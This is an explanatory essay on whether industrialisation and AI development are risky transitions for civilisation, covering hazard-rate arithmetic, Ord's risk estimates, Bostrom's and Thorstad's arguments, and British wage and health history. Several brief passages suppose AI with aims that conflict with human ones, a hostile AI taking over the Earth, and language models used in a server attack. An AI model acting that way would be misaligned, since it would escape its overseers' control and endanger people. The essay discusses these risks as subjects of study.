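# Industrialisation and AI Development as Risky Transitions for Civilisation

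## Background: industrial growth, AI and the dispute over speed

The Industrial Revolution gave societies machines, fossil energy and, after some delay, sustained growth in income. Artificial intelligence (AI), the building of computer systems that do work that used to require human thought, may bring a change of similar size. Some writers call such a period of fast technological development a risky transition, meaning a dangerous period between two longer-lasting states of civilisation. On this view, humanity could emerge safer than before, or it might not survive. People who accept this description disagree about whether the danger is a reason to proceed carefully or to get through the transition quickly.

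### Before and after coal

Historians usually say the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and date its first phase from about 1760 to 1840. Until then, most societies relied on human and animal muscle for heavy work, burned wood for heat, and used wind and running water to drive mills. A region could use only as much of this energy as its fields, forests and rivers supplied. Coal eased that limit. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes fossil fuels as access to some of the sunlight that fell on the Earth over millions of years. The steam engine turned the heat of burning coal into motion, at first to pump water out of mines and later to drive spinning machines, looms and locomotives. Factories could then make goods faster and more cheaply, and railways carried them over long distances.

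World output also grew before coal, but very slowly. In the economist Angus Maddison's older estimates, published in the OECD's *The World Economy*, average income per person rose by about half between 1000 and 1820, while population quadrupled. Total output therefore rose about sixfold in 820 years, or roughly 0.2% a year, which means it doubled about every three centuries. Maddison put growth at 1.6% a year from 1820 to 1950 and 3.9% from 1950 to 1998, which cut the doubling time to about 44 years and then to about 18.

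The Maddison Project, an international group of economic historians, has continued this work. Its 2023 release covers 169 countries. *The Maddison Project* (2024), the University of Groningen's announcement of that release, reports that average output per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to nearly 14 times its 1820 level. The regional figures below come from the project's previous release, which two of its historians, Bolt and van Zanden, set out in a chapter for the OECD. They are in 2011 US dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

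| Year | World output per person | Western Europe | East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | $1,174 | $2,307 | $1,089 |
| 1850 | $1,225 | $2,678 | $900 |
| 1900 | $2,212 | $4,724 | $1,086 |
| 1950 | $3,351 | $7,263 | $1,122 |
| 2000 | $9,915 | $32,536 | $8,164 |
| 2016 | $14,700 | $38,511 | $15,698 |

Output per person in East Asia hardly changed between 1820 and 1950, while in Western Europe it tripled. East Asia's output per person then grew fourteenfold in 66 years. Industrial growth reached different parts of the world up to two centuries apart, so any single date for the transition applies only to a particular place. In north-western Europe, growth also began long before the Industrial Revolution. Bolt and van Zanden find that output per person around the North Sea tripled between 1347 and 1820, and they attribute most of the region's early lead to slow growth before the Industrial Revolution.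 Ord's statement that income per person stayed close to subsistence until 200 years ago is fair for the world as a whole, but it does not capture this earlier regional growth.

No official statistics fully cover output before 1900, so historians often infer it from wages and from the share of people who lived in towns, as the Maddison researchers warn in the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. The estimates also depend on which year's prices are used to compare countries. When Bolt and van Zanden projected the 2011 price comparisons backwards, Iraq implausibly came out as the richest country in the world in 1820. Their later paper, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2025), keeps Maddison's 1990 comparison as the anchor for the historical figures. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, last updated in July 2026, still takes its growth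 rates before 1820 from Maddison's own database. The 0.2% is therefore best read as an order of magnitude. The break after 1820 is more certain, because output per person would still have risen about sevenfold by 2020 even if the true world average in 1820 were double the estimate.

Living standards rose with industrial growth. By Ord's figures, 95% of people lived on less than two dollars a day (adjusted for prices) before the Industrial Revolution, compared with 10% when he wrote, and life expectancy rose from between 20 and 30 years to 72. He also counts the Industrial Revolution among the most destabilising periods in history, with exploitative labour, a widening gap between rich and poor countries, and greenhouse gases that industry still emits. Supporters of faster growth cite the gains in income and life expectancy, while critics cite these harms.

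### Why AI is at the centre, and who disagrees

Computing, biotechnology and AI are all developing quickly, but most of the dispute is about AI because it could change so much else. Steam engines replaced muscle, but AI systems already write software, translate, analyse data and help with scientific work. A sufficiently capable system could do much of the research that produces new technologies, both harmful and protective, so progress in AI could speed up fields far from computing. Other worries are specific to AI, namely that its developers may lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or that a small group may use such systems to take lasting power. In 2020 Ord named advanced AI and biotechnology as emerging risks that might prove much greater over the coming century than nuclear war and climate change.

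The dispute over speed has four overlapping camps. Accelerationists want technological or economic development to go faster because they expect the benefits to outweigh the dangers. Advocates of a pause or slowdown want AI developers to hold back until safety research and regulation catch up. Advocates of degrowth or a steady-state economy want rich societies to shrink production or hold it level because they think continued expansion will exceed what the planet can sustain. Advocates of differential technological development want to change the direction of research instead of its overall speed, so that protective technologies arrive before the dangers they protect against.

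The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) links *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for an AI pause. Both treat slower development as a route to survival, but they would slow different things. Many supporters of a pause want AI laboratories to stop for a time and still want more houses, power stations and medicines.

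### Measuring the danger

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord's examples of such a loss are a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia with no way out. A world war or a dark age lasting several centuries would not qualify if civilisation could still recover, however many people died. The definition is deliberately strict because the argument about survival concerns permanent losses.

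The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, written X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, which is the area under a graph of the hazard rate against time. Adding up the hazard rate over a limited period, such as the next century, gives the risk for that period.

To turn hazard into a chance of survival, cut the future into very short intervals. If the hazard rate is δ and an interval has length dt, civilisation gets through that interval with probability 1 − δ·dt. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these numbers. For short intervals 1 − δ·dt is practically equal to exp(−δ·dt), and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The exponents add up to −X, so the probability of survival S is

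S = exp(−X)

If a hazard rate of 0.1% a year lasts for 100 years, then X = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, S = exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Simple addition would give 10%, which is too high because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so the hazard in later years applies only if civilisation has survived until then. For the same reason, X is not a probability and can be larger than 1. If the 0.1% hazard lasts for 1,000 years, X is 1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. After 10,000 years, X is 10 and the chance of survival is about one in 22,000.

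If that hazard continued for ever, X would be infinite and S would be zero, so even a small constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. Suppose instead that the hazard is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves in every century after it. The contributions to X are then 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.2, and civilisation has an 82% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. But the hazard must fall fast enough. If it is half its first-century level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, it approaches zero but X is still infinite, and catastrophe is again certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general condition that civilisation has a chance of lasting only if X is finite. Anyone who believes that the hazard is high today and still hopes for a very long future must therefore believe that the danger is temporary, an idea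 known by the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils".

The 0.1% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at least have a long record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. Human-made dangers have no comparable record, because nuclear weapons are only about eighty years old, advanced AI is newer still, and a catastrophe of the relevant kind would leave no one to record it. Estimates of these hazards therefore rest on models and expert judgement, and any error in them carries through the formula to the result.

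### Faster, slower, stopped

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define acceleration and deceleration by treating the overall state of technology as a single number, A, which rises over time. Acceleration makes A rise faster, so civilisation passes through the same levels of technology in the same order but spends less time at each. Under deceleration, it spends more time at each level but still reaches them all. A temporary acceleration leaves the world ahead of its old schedule by a fixed amount of time, while a permanent one moves it further ahead every year.

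Stagnation is a permanent stop at one level. It differs in kind from deceleration, however extreme, because a stagnant civilisation never reaches later technologies, including both the dangerous ones and those that might have made it safe. An AI pause of some months or years counts as deceleration because development resumes afterwards. A permanent worldwide ban on more advanced AI would be stagnation in that field, even if the rest of the economy kept growing.

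A single number for technology represents real policies poorly, because they seldom change the pace of everything equally. A government can fund vaccines and restrict the tools for engineering pathogens, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may well lower the risk of pandemics more than a general change of speed. The phrase "accelerating AI" has the same problem. If AI capabilities advance quickly while safety methods, laws and institutions keep to their old pace, the world reaches a different combination of powers and protections, perhaps a worse one, rather than the same future sooner.

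### Three questions that run together

To call a period a "risky transition" is to claim that the hazard rate is higher during it than before, and that the rate will fall afterwards if civilisation survives. Each claim needs its own evidence, since the first could be true without the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad that believers in a "time of perils" have mostly asserted the later fall without a strong defence of it. The description may also fit industrialisation but not AI, or the reverse.

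Whether faster or slower development is safer depends on what causes the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take seriously the idea of a "time of perils", a period of high hazard that could give way to a safe future, and argue that speed usually helps because a faster civilisation leaves its dangerous stages sooner. Someone who thinks the danger lies in developing new systems before anybody understands them can agree that the hazard is high today and that a safe future is possible, but conclude that haste would prevent humanity from reaching it.

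People who agree on every risk estimate and date in a forecast could still disagree about slowing AI, because they differ on whose interests count. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing AI by ten years would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point but also delay new medical treatments by ten years. Some people alive now would die of diseases that the treatments would have cured. The gain in safety would go partly to people now living and partly to later generations. Ord estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion years, long enough for trillions of human lives. Someone who gives those possible lives full weight will probably accept the delay, while someone who counts only people who already exist may refuse it, especially for the sake of the old and the ill.

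## What makes a period a risky transition

A period must meet four conditions to count as a risky transition. First, society before the period must differ in kind from society after it, as a country of farms and workshops differs from one of factories and power stations. Second, the hazard to civilisation as a whole must be higher during the period than before it. Third, that hazard must fall again if civilisation survives. Fourth, what people do during the period must affect civilisation's chances of surviving it.

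The condition about people's conduct excludes dangers that nobody can influence. If the Earth were about to spend two centuries crossing a dense field of comets that nobody could deflect, the hazard would rise and later fall whatever people did. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord compared humanity to someone walking along a narrow ledge beside a sheer drop. Humanity has to cross the ledge to continue on its route, but the care it takes affects its chances.

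Someone can agree that the present is dangerous but deny that it is a risky transition. They might think the danger is permanent. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% in this century and in every later one, surviving this century does not make the next one safer. A more pessimistic view is that civilisation has entered a terminal phase, in which new technologies keep adding to the danger until one of them ends civilisation. On that view, permanently halting development would at least stop the danger from rising. Someone who thinks the present is a risky transition has a reason to reject such a halt, because it might leave civilisation stuck in the dangerous period.

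Other periods are terrible without threatening civilisation. In his talk *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord said that Covid-19 may have killed more than 25 million people but was not an existential risk. Such upheavals may deserve urgent action for the sake of the people they harm, but arguments based on the loss of all later generations do not apply to them.

### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

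The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk builds up for as long as civilisation stays at a given level of technology. An asteroid strike is the standard example, since the chance of a collision grows with every year in which humanity cannot deflect asteroids. Step risk, which Ord and others call "transition risk", comes from developing a new technology. The EA Forum entry *State vs step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example.

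Speed affects state risks and step risks differently. Asteroids are a state risk, so halving the time humanity is exposed to them roughly halves the risk. Bostrom compares step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Going slowly helps only if the walker uses the time to look for mines.

Delaying a dangerous technology can reduce its step risk by allowing more preparation, but it prolongs exposure to state risks. Suppose civilisation waits T years before building the technology, faces a state hazard of δ a year while it waits, and then has a probability p of catastrophe at the step itself. Its chance of surviving both is exp(−δT) × (1 − p). With a hazard of 0.1% a year, a wait of 50 years and a step risk of 10%, that chance is about 86%. Waiting another 50 years improves it only if the extra preparation cuts the step risk below about 5.4%. According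 to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable.

Some human-made risks are lasting dangers rather than steps. Nuclear war remains possible for as long as countries keep arsenals, and engineered pandemics may remain possible for as long as people know how to make pathogens. The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk comes from steps because most of it is human-made, but that conclusion holds only if AI is as large a part of the total as Ord believes.

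### The argument for a time of perils

The time-of-perils hypothesis applies the description to the present. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagined that civilisations on many planets discover science, gain the power to save and to take lives on a vast scale, and then either agree on limits or perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011), where he called the present the "hinge of history". He thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Ord's version has four premises:

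1. Humanity has had the power to destroy itself since the middle of the twentieth century, and technology keeps adding to that power.
2. Its foresight, restraint and ability to cooperate have lagged behind, so the hazard is now far above its natural level.
3. Humanity can close this gap within a few centuries.
4. Once it has done so, it can keep the hazard very low for good.

Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because a civilisation that failed to learn restraint would not survive much longer than that. He calls the safe condition at the end "existential security", in which humanity has dealt with the current dangers and built institutions that stop new ones from growing.

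In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from natural causes at 1 in 10,000. Four years later, *The Precipice Revisited* described how he thought the largest risks had changed.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
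| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| AI with aims that conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

These four come to about 13.5%, and most of the rest of his 1 in 6 comes from other or unforeseen human-made dangers. He came to see climate risk as lower, partly because emissions were no longer following the worst standard scenario. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme heating less probable. Nuclear risk rose with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics, he weighed the rapid development of Covid vaccines against low spending on pandemic defence and the chance that AI would help people make biological weapons.

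Ord gave no new total because he had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, The Generalist's page for a later podcast interview, still gives his estimate as roughly 1 in 6. However, his 2024 assessment of AI is now dated. He took some comfort from the fact that language models do not inherently pursue goals by acting in the world, although he expected people to build agents out of them. Developers have since done so, and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mentions that language models were used in an attack on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

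Critics doubt that anyone can put numbers on such events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no validated model or method supports these probabilities, so a government could not justify acting on them to its citizens. Harford reports that even the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10% chance of doom was "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Ord accepts much of this criticism, and in a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he asks readers to treat his figures as orders of magnitude.

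Ord's estimate of the total risk could be far too high and still support the claim that the hazard has risen. If it were a hundred times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 600 a century, still nearly 17 times his figure for natural causes. His estimate does not support the claim that the hazard will fall, because a high estimate for this century is no evidence about the next.

### Bostrom's urn

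In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason to think the danger will not fall by itself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but it has no way to un-invent a technology if it does.

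His best-known illustration is nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium or plutonium. These are too hard for most groups other than states to produce, but nobody could have known this before physicists worked out the details. If someone had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, millions of people would have had the power to destroy a city, and a few of them would have used it.

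If each major invention has a 1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of avoiding one is about 37% over 100 inventions and below 1% over 500. Under these assumptions, further progress makes disaster almost certain, so the period is the terminal phase rather than a risky transition. But Bostrom's prediction of devastation at some level of technology applies only while civilisation remains in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from causing mass destruction, no world body can reliably stop states, and some people would choose to cause it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, a threshold well below existential catastrophe.

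The urn analogy leaves out that one invention can make another less dangerous. Ord gives the example of sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new virus before anyone showed symptoms. He adds that such methods systematically help defenders more than attackers. Enough inventions of this kind could make later balls safer to draw, but they may not arrive in time, and protection against viruses would not help against a homemade bomb. Bostrom's solution is much stronger policing and global governance, but this could lead to a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, which Ord also counts as an existential danger.

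### Thorstad's arithmetic

Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, because so many future lives depend on it. Thorstad argues that these beliefs pull against each other. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century has the same risk r of extinction, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and extinction ends all value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is therefore

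(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

With a constant risk of r = 20% per century, the expected future is 4 centuries long, and with r = 0.1% it is 999. A high constant risk therefore leaves less future to save.

Suppose that people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk, which lowers it from r to (1 − f)r, and that later centuries keep their old risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains this century and, on average, (1 − r)/r more. The total is 1 + (1 − r)/r = 1/r centuries, worth v/r. The value of the action is the added chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

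fr × v/r = fv

The risk level cancels out. If r is 20%, removing a tenth of it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5 centuries, so the action is worth a tenth of a century. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the action is again worth a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. That is still a lot of good, since a century includes everything worthwhile in billions of lives. Thorstad allows that some safety work may be well worth its cost, but he disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than relieving poverty or disease.

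Because the model could be criticised as too simple, Thorstad modifies it in several ways. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

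Exponential growth in value is a harder case for Thorstad. With a constant 20% risk, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last for ever, or only about 0.2% more each year. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to continue indefinitely, and that more output need not mean proportionally more well-being. Those are good reasons to doubt endless growth, but a long period of exponential growth would still raise his figures.

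He thinks the most promising repair is the time-of-perils hypothesis itself. Let the high risk r last for N centuries and then drop to a much lower level s. A safe future is then worth V = v(1 − s)/s, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V

The first part is the value the action adds during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than v. The second is the added chance of reaching the safe future multiplied by the value of that future. The table shows Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%, measured in centuries at today's value.

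| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

His text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table both give 16. Values are large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and should spend heavily on protection, because a long life may follow. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

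Ord can accept this arithmetic, because he never claimed that 1 in 6 would apply to every century. He can also point out that the hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Someone who gives a one-in-ten chance to the best case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the action at about 16 centuries. If they give it one chance in a thousand, the value drops to about a quarter of a century. The dispute is therefore about how likely we are to face a short period of danger followed by very low risk.

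### What could make the hazard fall

Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, but in the later paper he claims only that it lacks good support. Pessimists think current risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be even more powerful, so Thorstad thinks they need a specific reason to expect the danger to shrink.

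Better institutions are the reason Sagan and Ord stress most. Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues like those of an adult, such as patience, prudence and unity, and he suggested to Fitch that parliaments could reserve seats for representatives of future generations. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He reasons that a country with 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect if it merged into a world government, so unity would give it at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the factor is below seven. Voters would also resist a government far more patient than they are.

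The figure of twenty, however, measures how much more a united government would care, not how far the hazard would fall. A government without rivals would have no arms races, and ending them might do more for safety than any increase in concern. Ord still needs to explain how such a government would come about and how people would keep it from becoming the tyranny he fears.

Wealth might help as well, because people who already live comfortably gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Some economists infer an existential risk Kuznets curve, a hazard rate that first rises as societies grow richer and then falls as they pay more for safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption drives the largest risks. Advances in technology make AI and engineered pathogens more dangerous, whatever people consume. Spending on safety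 can also backfire, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could direct one towards it. Ord himself regards research on such systems as a bad idea. And countries that can afford safety may not pay for it, because each would like the others to bear the cost.

Sagan also thought that a civilisation had to settle other planets to survive. Thorstad agrees that this would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from such natural dangers at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. Colonists on Mars would be little safer from a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth, and people who could release a deadly pathogen here could probably send it there. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, because nothing can travel faster than light, but they would take many millennia to build, which is too long for a time of perils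 that has to end within a few centuries.

In a 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives seven reasons to expect the risk per century to approach zero, including cheap detection and sterilisation against biological threats, local production that could restart after a disaster, and settlements in space. Combining these protections is a fair reply to objections that consider each one alone. A twentyfold reduction would bring a 20% risk down to 1%, and a further tenfold reduction would bring it to 0.1%. But the reductions multiply in this way only if each one applies to all the remaining risk. Space settlements and local factories would do little against a hostile AI, so AI could keep the total high even if every other risk disappeared.

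Shulman's list therefore depends heavily on aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want. He expects such systems to block threats from misaligned ones and to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper, so his case against the hypothesis doesn't address the argument that many of its supporters rely on most. Aligned AI could make the dangerous period short and the later risk very low, which is the combination Thorstad's table requires. But people would first have to survive building it, which Ord rates as the largest danger of the century. They would also have to decide who controls it, because a system that could enforce peace for billions of years could also keep a dictatorship in power for that long.

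## Whether the Industrial Revolution fits the description

People who call the Industrial Revolution a dangerous transition may mean that it harmed those who lived through it, that it could have ended civilisation at the time, or that it began a dangerous period that has not finished. These claims are separate, because children could die young in Manchester in 1840 without civilisation being at risk, and burning coal could endanger later generations even if the people burning it lived well.

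### Wages and output in Britain

Britain industrialised first, and its records are the most closely studied. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described factory owners growing rich while most workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, checked that description against modern estimates. He took output per worker from national accounts reconstructed by the economic historians Crafts and Harley, and real wages from Charles Feinstein's index, which divides manual workers' average earnings by the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46%, but the real wage rose by only 12%. If wages had kept pace with output, the average worker in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. From 1840 to 1900 the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

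| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy. New machines raised the demand for capital, both for factories and for houses and streets in the growing towns. Workers saved almost nothing, so landlords and capitalists had to supply the money, which they did out of higher profits. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of these profits, and once the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, wages rose along with output.

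When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because employers no longer had to equip so many extra workers. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, output per worker did not grow.

Gregory Clark, another economic historian, believes that workers gained more than this. He estimates that wages rose faster than Feinstein thought and output rose more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. His wage figures use a different price index, and his output figures are based on the view that property owners in 1801 hid more income from the tax collector than earlier historians had assumed. Allen replies that an index built from the best parts of both men's work is much closer to Feinstein's, and that even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one.

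More recent estimates also show a smaller gap. The American technology think tank ITIF (2020) quotes figures from Nicholas Crafts that put wage growth at 12% and growth in output per worker at 16% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of what workers bought rose relative to the prices of what they made. For example, a mill owner might pay the same share of his sales in wages while bread prices and rents rose faster than the price of cloth.

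All these series share a weakness, because historians usually know what a labourer earned in a day but not how many days he worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoid this problem by using payments to workers hired by the year. They conclude that the older estimates understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. However, they attribute much of the growth in income to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more. Extra income is a smaller gain if people give up rest to earn it than if it comes from better pay.

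A fair test also compares these workers with people in a Britain that had not industrialised, not only with their grandparents. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, modelled wages and population in England from 1570 to 1850. Before 1760 the population could grow by 0.4% a year without pushing real wages down, and after 1760 by 1.5%. In their simulations, the population surge of the early industrial decades would have been catastrophic for wages had it come earlier. Compared with that outcome, flat wages were an achievement. This comparison assumes that the population would have surged without industrialisation. If industrial jobs encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children, industrialisation helped cause the downward pressure on wages that it then offset.

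### Who was harmed

David Manheim goes much further in his post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*. He accepts that industrialisation was good in the long run, but claims it harmed the vast majority of those it immediately affected, for close to a century. His evidence is mostly about health: factory deaths, pollution, and disease in crowded towns, where mortality rose until sanitation improved later in the nineteenth century.

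The evidence on towns supports him. Official life tables for 1841 put life expectancy at birth at about 41 years in England and Wales, 45 in rural Surrey and only about 26 in Liverpool. These averages are low partly because many children died in infancy. Adults usually lived past 26, but a family that moved to Liverpool for higher wages took a serious risk with its children's lives. Heights provide similar but less certain evidence. Army and prison records suggest that British men born around 1850 were shorter than those born around 1820, which points to worse food or more disease in childhood. But soldiers and prisoners were not typical men, and when civilian wages rose the army may have had to take poorer and shorter recruits.

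Child labour is harder to blame on industry alone. Children had always worked on farms and in cottages, and a commenter on Manheim's post points out that earlier societies were too poor to do without their labour. Factories and mines made children's work more regular and often more dangerous. Some of the workers were younger than nine, the minimum age that the Factory Act of 1833 set for most textile mills.

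Many of the worst effects fell outside Britain, on people not counted in British wage data. Lancashire's mills bought most of their cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. The United States census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. Slavery was far older than the mills, but their demand for cotton made it more profitable and helped it spread westwards. In India, cheap British yarn and cloth took work from hand spinners and weavers, under a colonial government that had little reason to protect them.

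Even so, Manheim's "vast majority" goes beyond the evidence. He writes, without citing a source, that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. That can hardly be right, since the population includes infants and the old, and Allen finds that mechanisation was still confined to a few industries. Manheim's wider list of harmful technologies came from ChatGPT, in answer to what he admits was a leading question. Most people alive in 1840 were farmers, in Asia and elsewhere, whose lives industry had barely changed.

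The narrower claim is better supported. The average British worker gained little for two generations, townspeople lost years of life, and enslaved and colonised people suffered some of the worst harm. But pre-industrial life was also grim. According to Ord, in 1800 no country had a life expectancy above 43, and only one person in ten could read and write. Without industrialisation, most later generations would probably have lived in those conditions.

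### Whether civilisation could have ended

None of this bears directly on the hazard rate, which concerns extinction or an equally permanent loss. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Nobody in 1800 or 1850 had a machine that could do this. Steam engines and blast furnaces killed people near them, and armies with better guns still had to reach their victims one region at a time.

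Disease is a more plausible candidate, because steamships and railways carried infections faster and crowded towns helped them spread. But a disease would have had to reach remote islands, forests and deserts and kill nearly everyone there. War could also kill huge numbers of people. Another commenter on Manheim's post puts the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion, from 1850 to 1864, at 20 to 30 million, roughly 2% of the people then alive. That loss was horrifying but far from the end of civilisation. No government could have imposed a permanent worldwide tyranny either, because none had the means to watch and control the whole planet or to stop its rivals from arming.

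Natural disasters provide a baseline for comparison. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated an upper limit on the natural extinction hazard from how long humans have already survived. If the hazard is μ a year, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt). A high μ would make such long survival very unlikely, so they set the limit at the value of μ that gives a 10% chance of surviving that long. They also used a much stricter threshold of one in a million.

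| Record of survival | Yearly hazard at the 10% limit | Yearly hazard at the one-in-a-million limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, using a 315,000-year-old fossil | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The often-quoted figure of 1 in 870,000 a year is therefore a likely upper limit. It also depends on earlier human species being a guide to our own. Over the 80 years from 1760 to 1840, an annual risk at that limit adds up to about 1 in 11,000. Industrialisation would have counted as a risky transition in those decades if it had added noticeably to this risk, but it is hard to name anything that could have done so.

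### What survival can prove

Civilisation's survival so far is only weak evidence that industrialisation was safe. By the same formula, a hazard of 1 in 115 a year would probably end civilisation within a century, but would still leave a 10% chance of surviving the roughly 266 years since 1760. If we count from the first atomic bomb in 1945, even a hazard of 1 in 35 a year would leave about a 10% chance of surviving until now.

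Historians can examine the record only if their civilisation survived, which can make industrialisation look safer than it was. If 1,000 planets each had a civilisation with a 90% chance of destroying itself as it industrialised, about 100 would survive, and historians on all 100 would find that their own civilisation came through. They would find the same thing if the risk were one in a million.

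The same worry applies to natural risk, since the human lineage may have faced a high hazard and lasted long enough to produce scientists only by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters. They answer that if the hazard were high, the species that survived to develop science would usually be those that did so early, so their scientists would look back on a shorter history than humans do. In their simplest model, allowing for this effect changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

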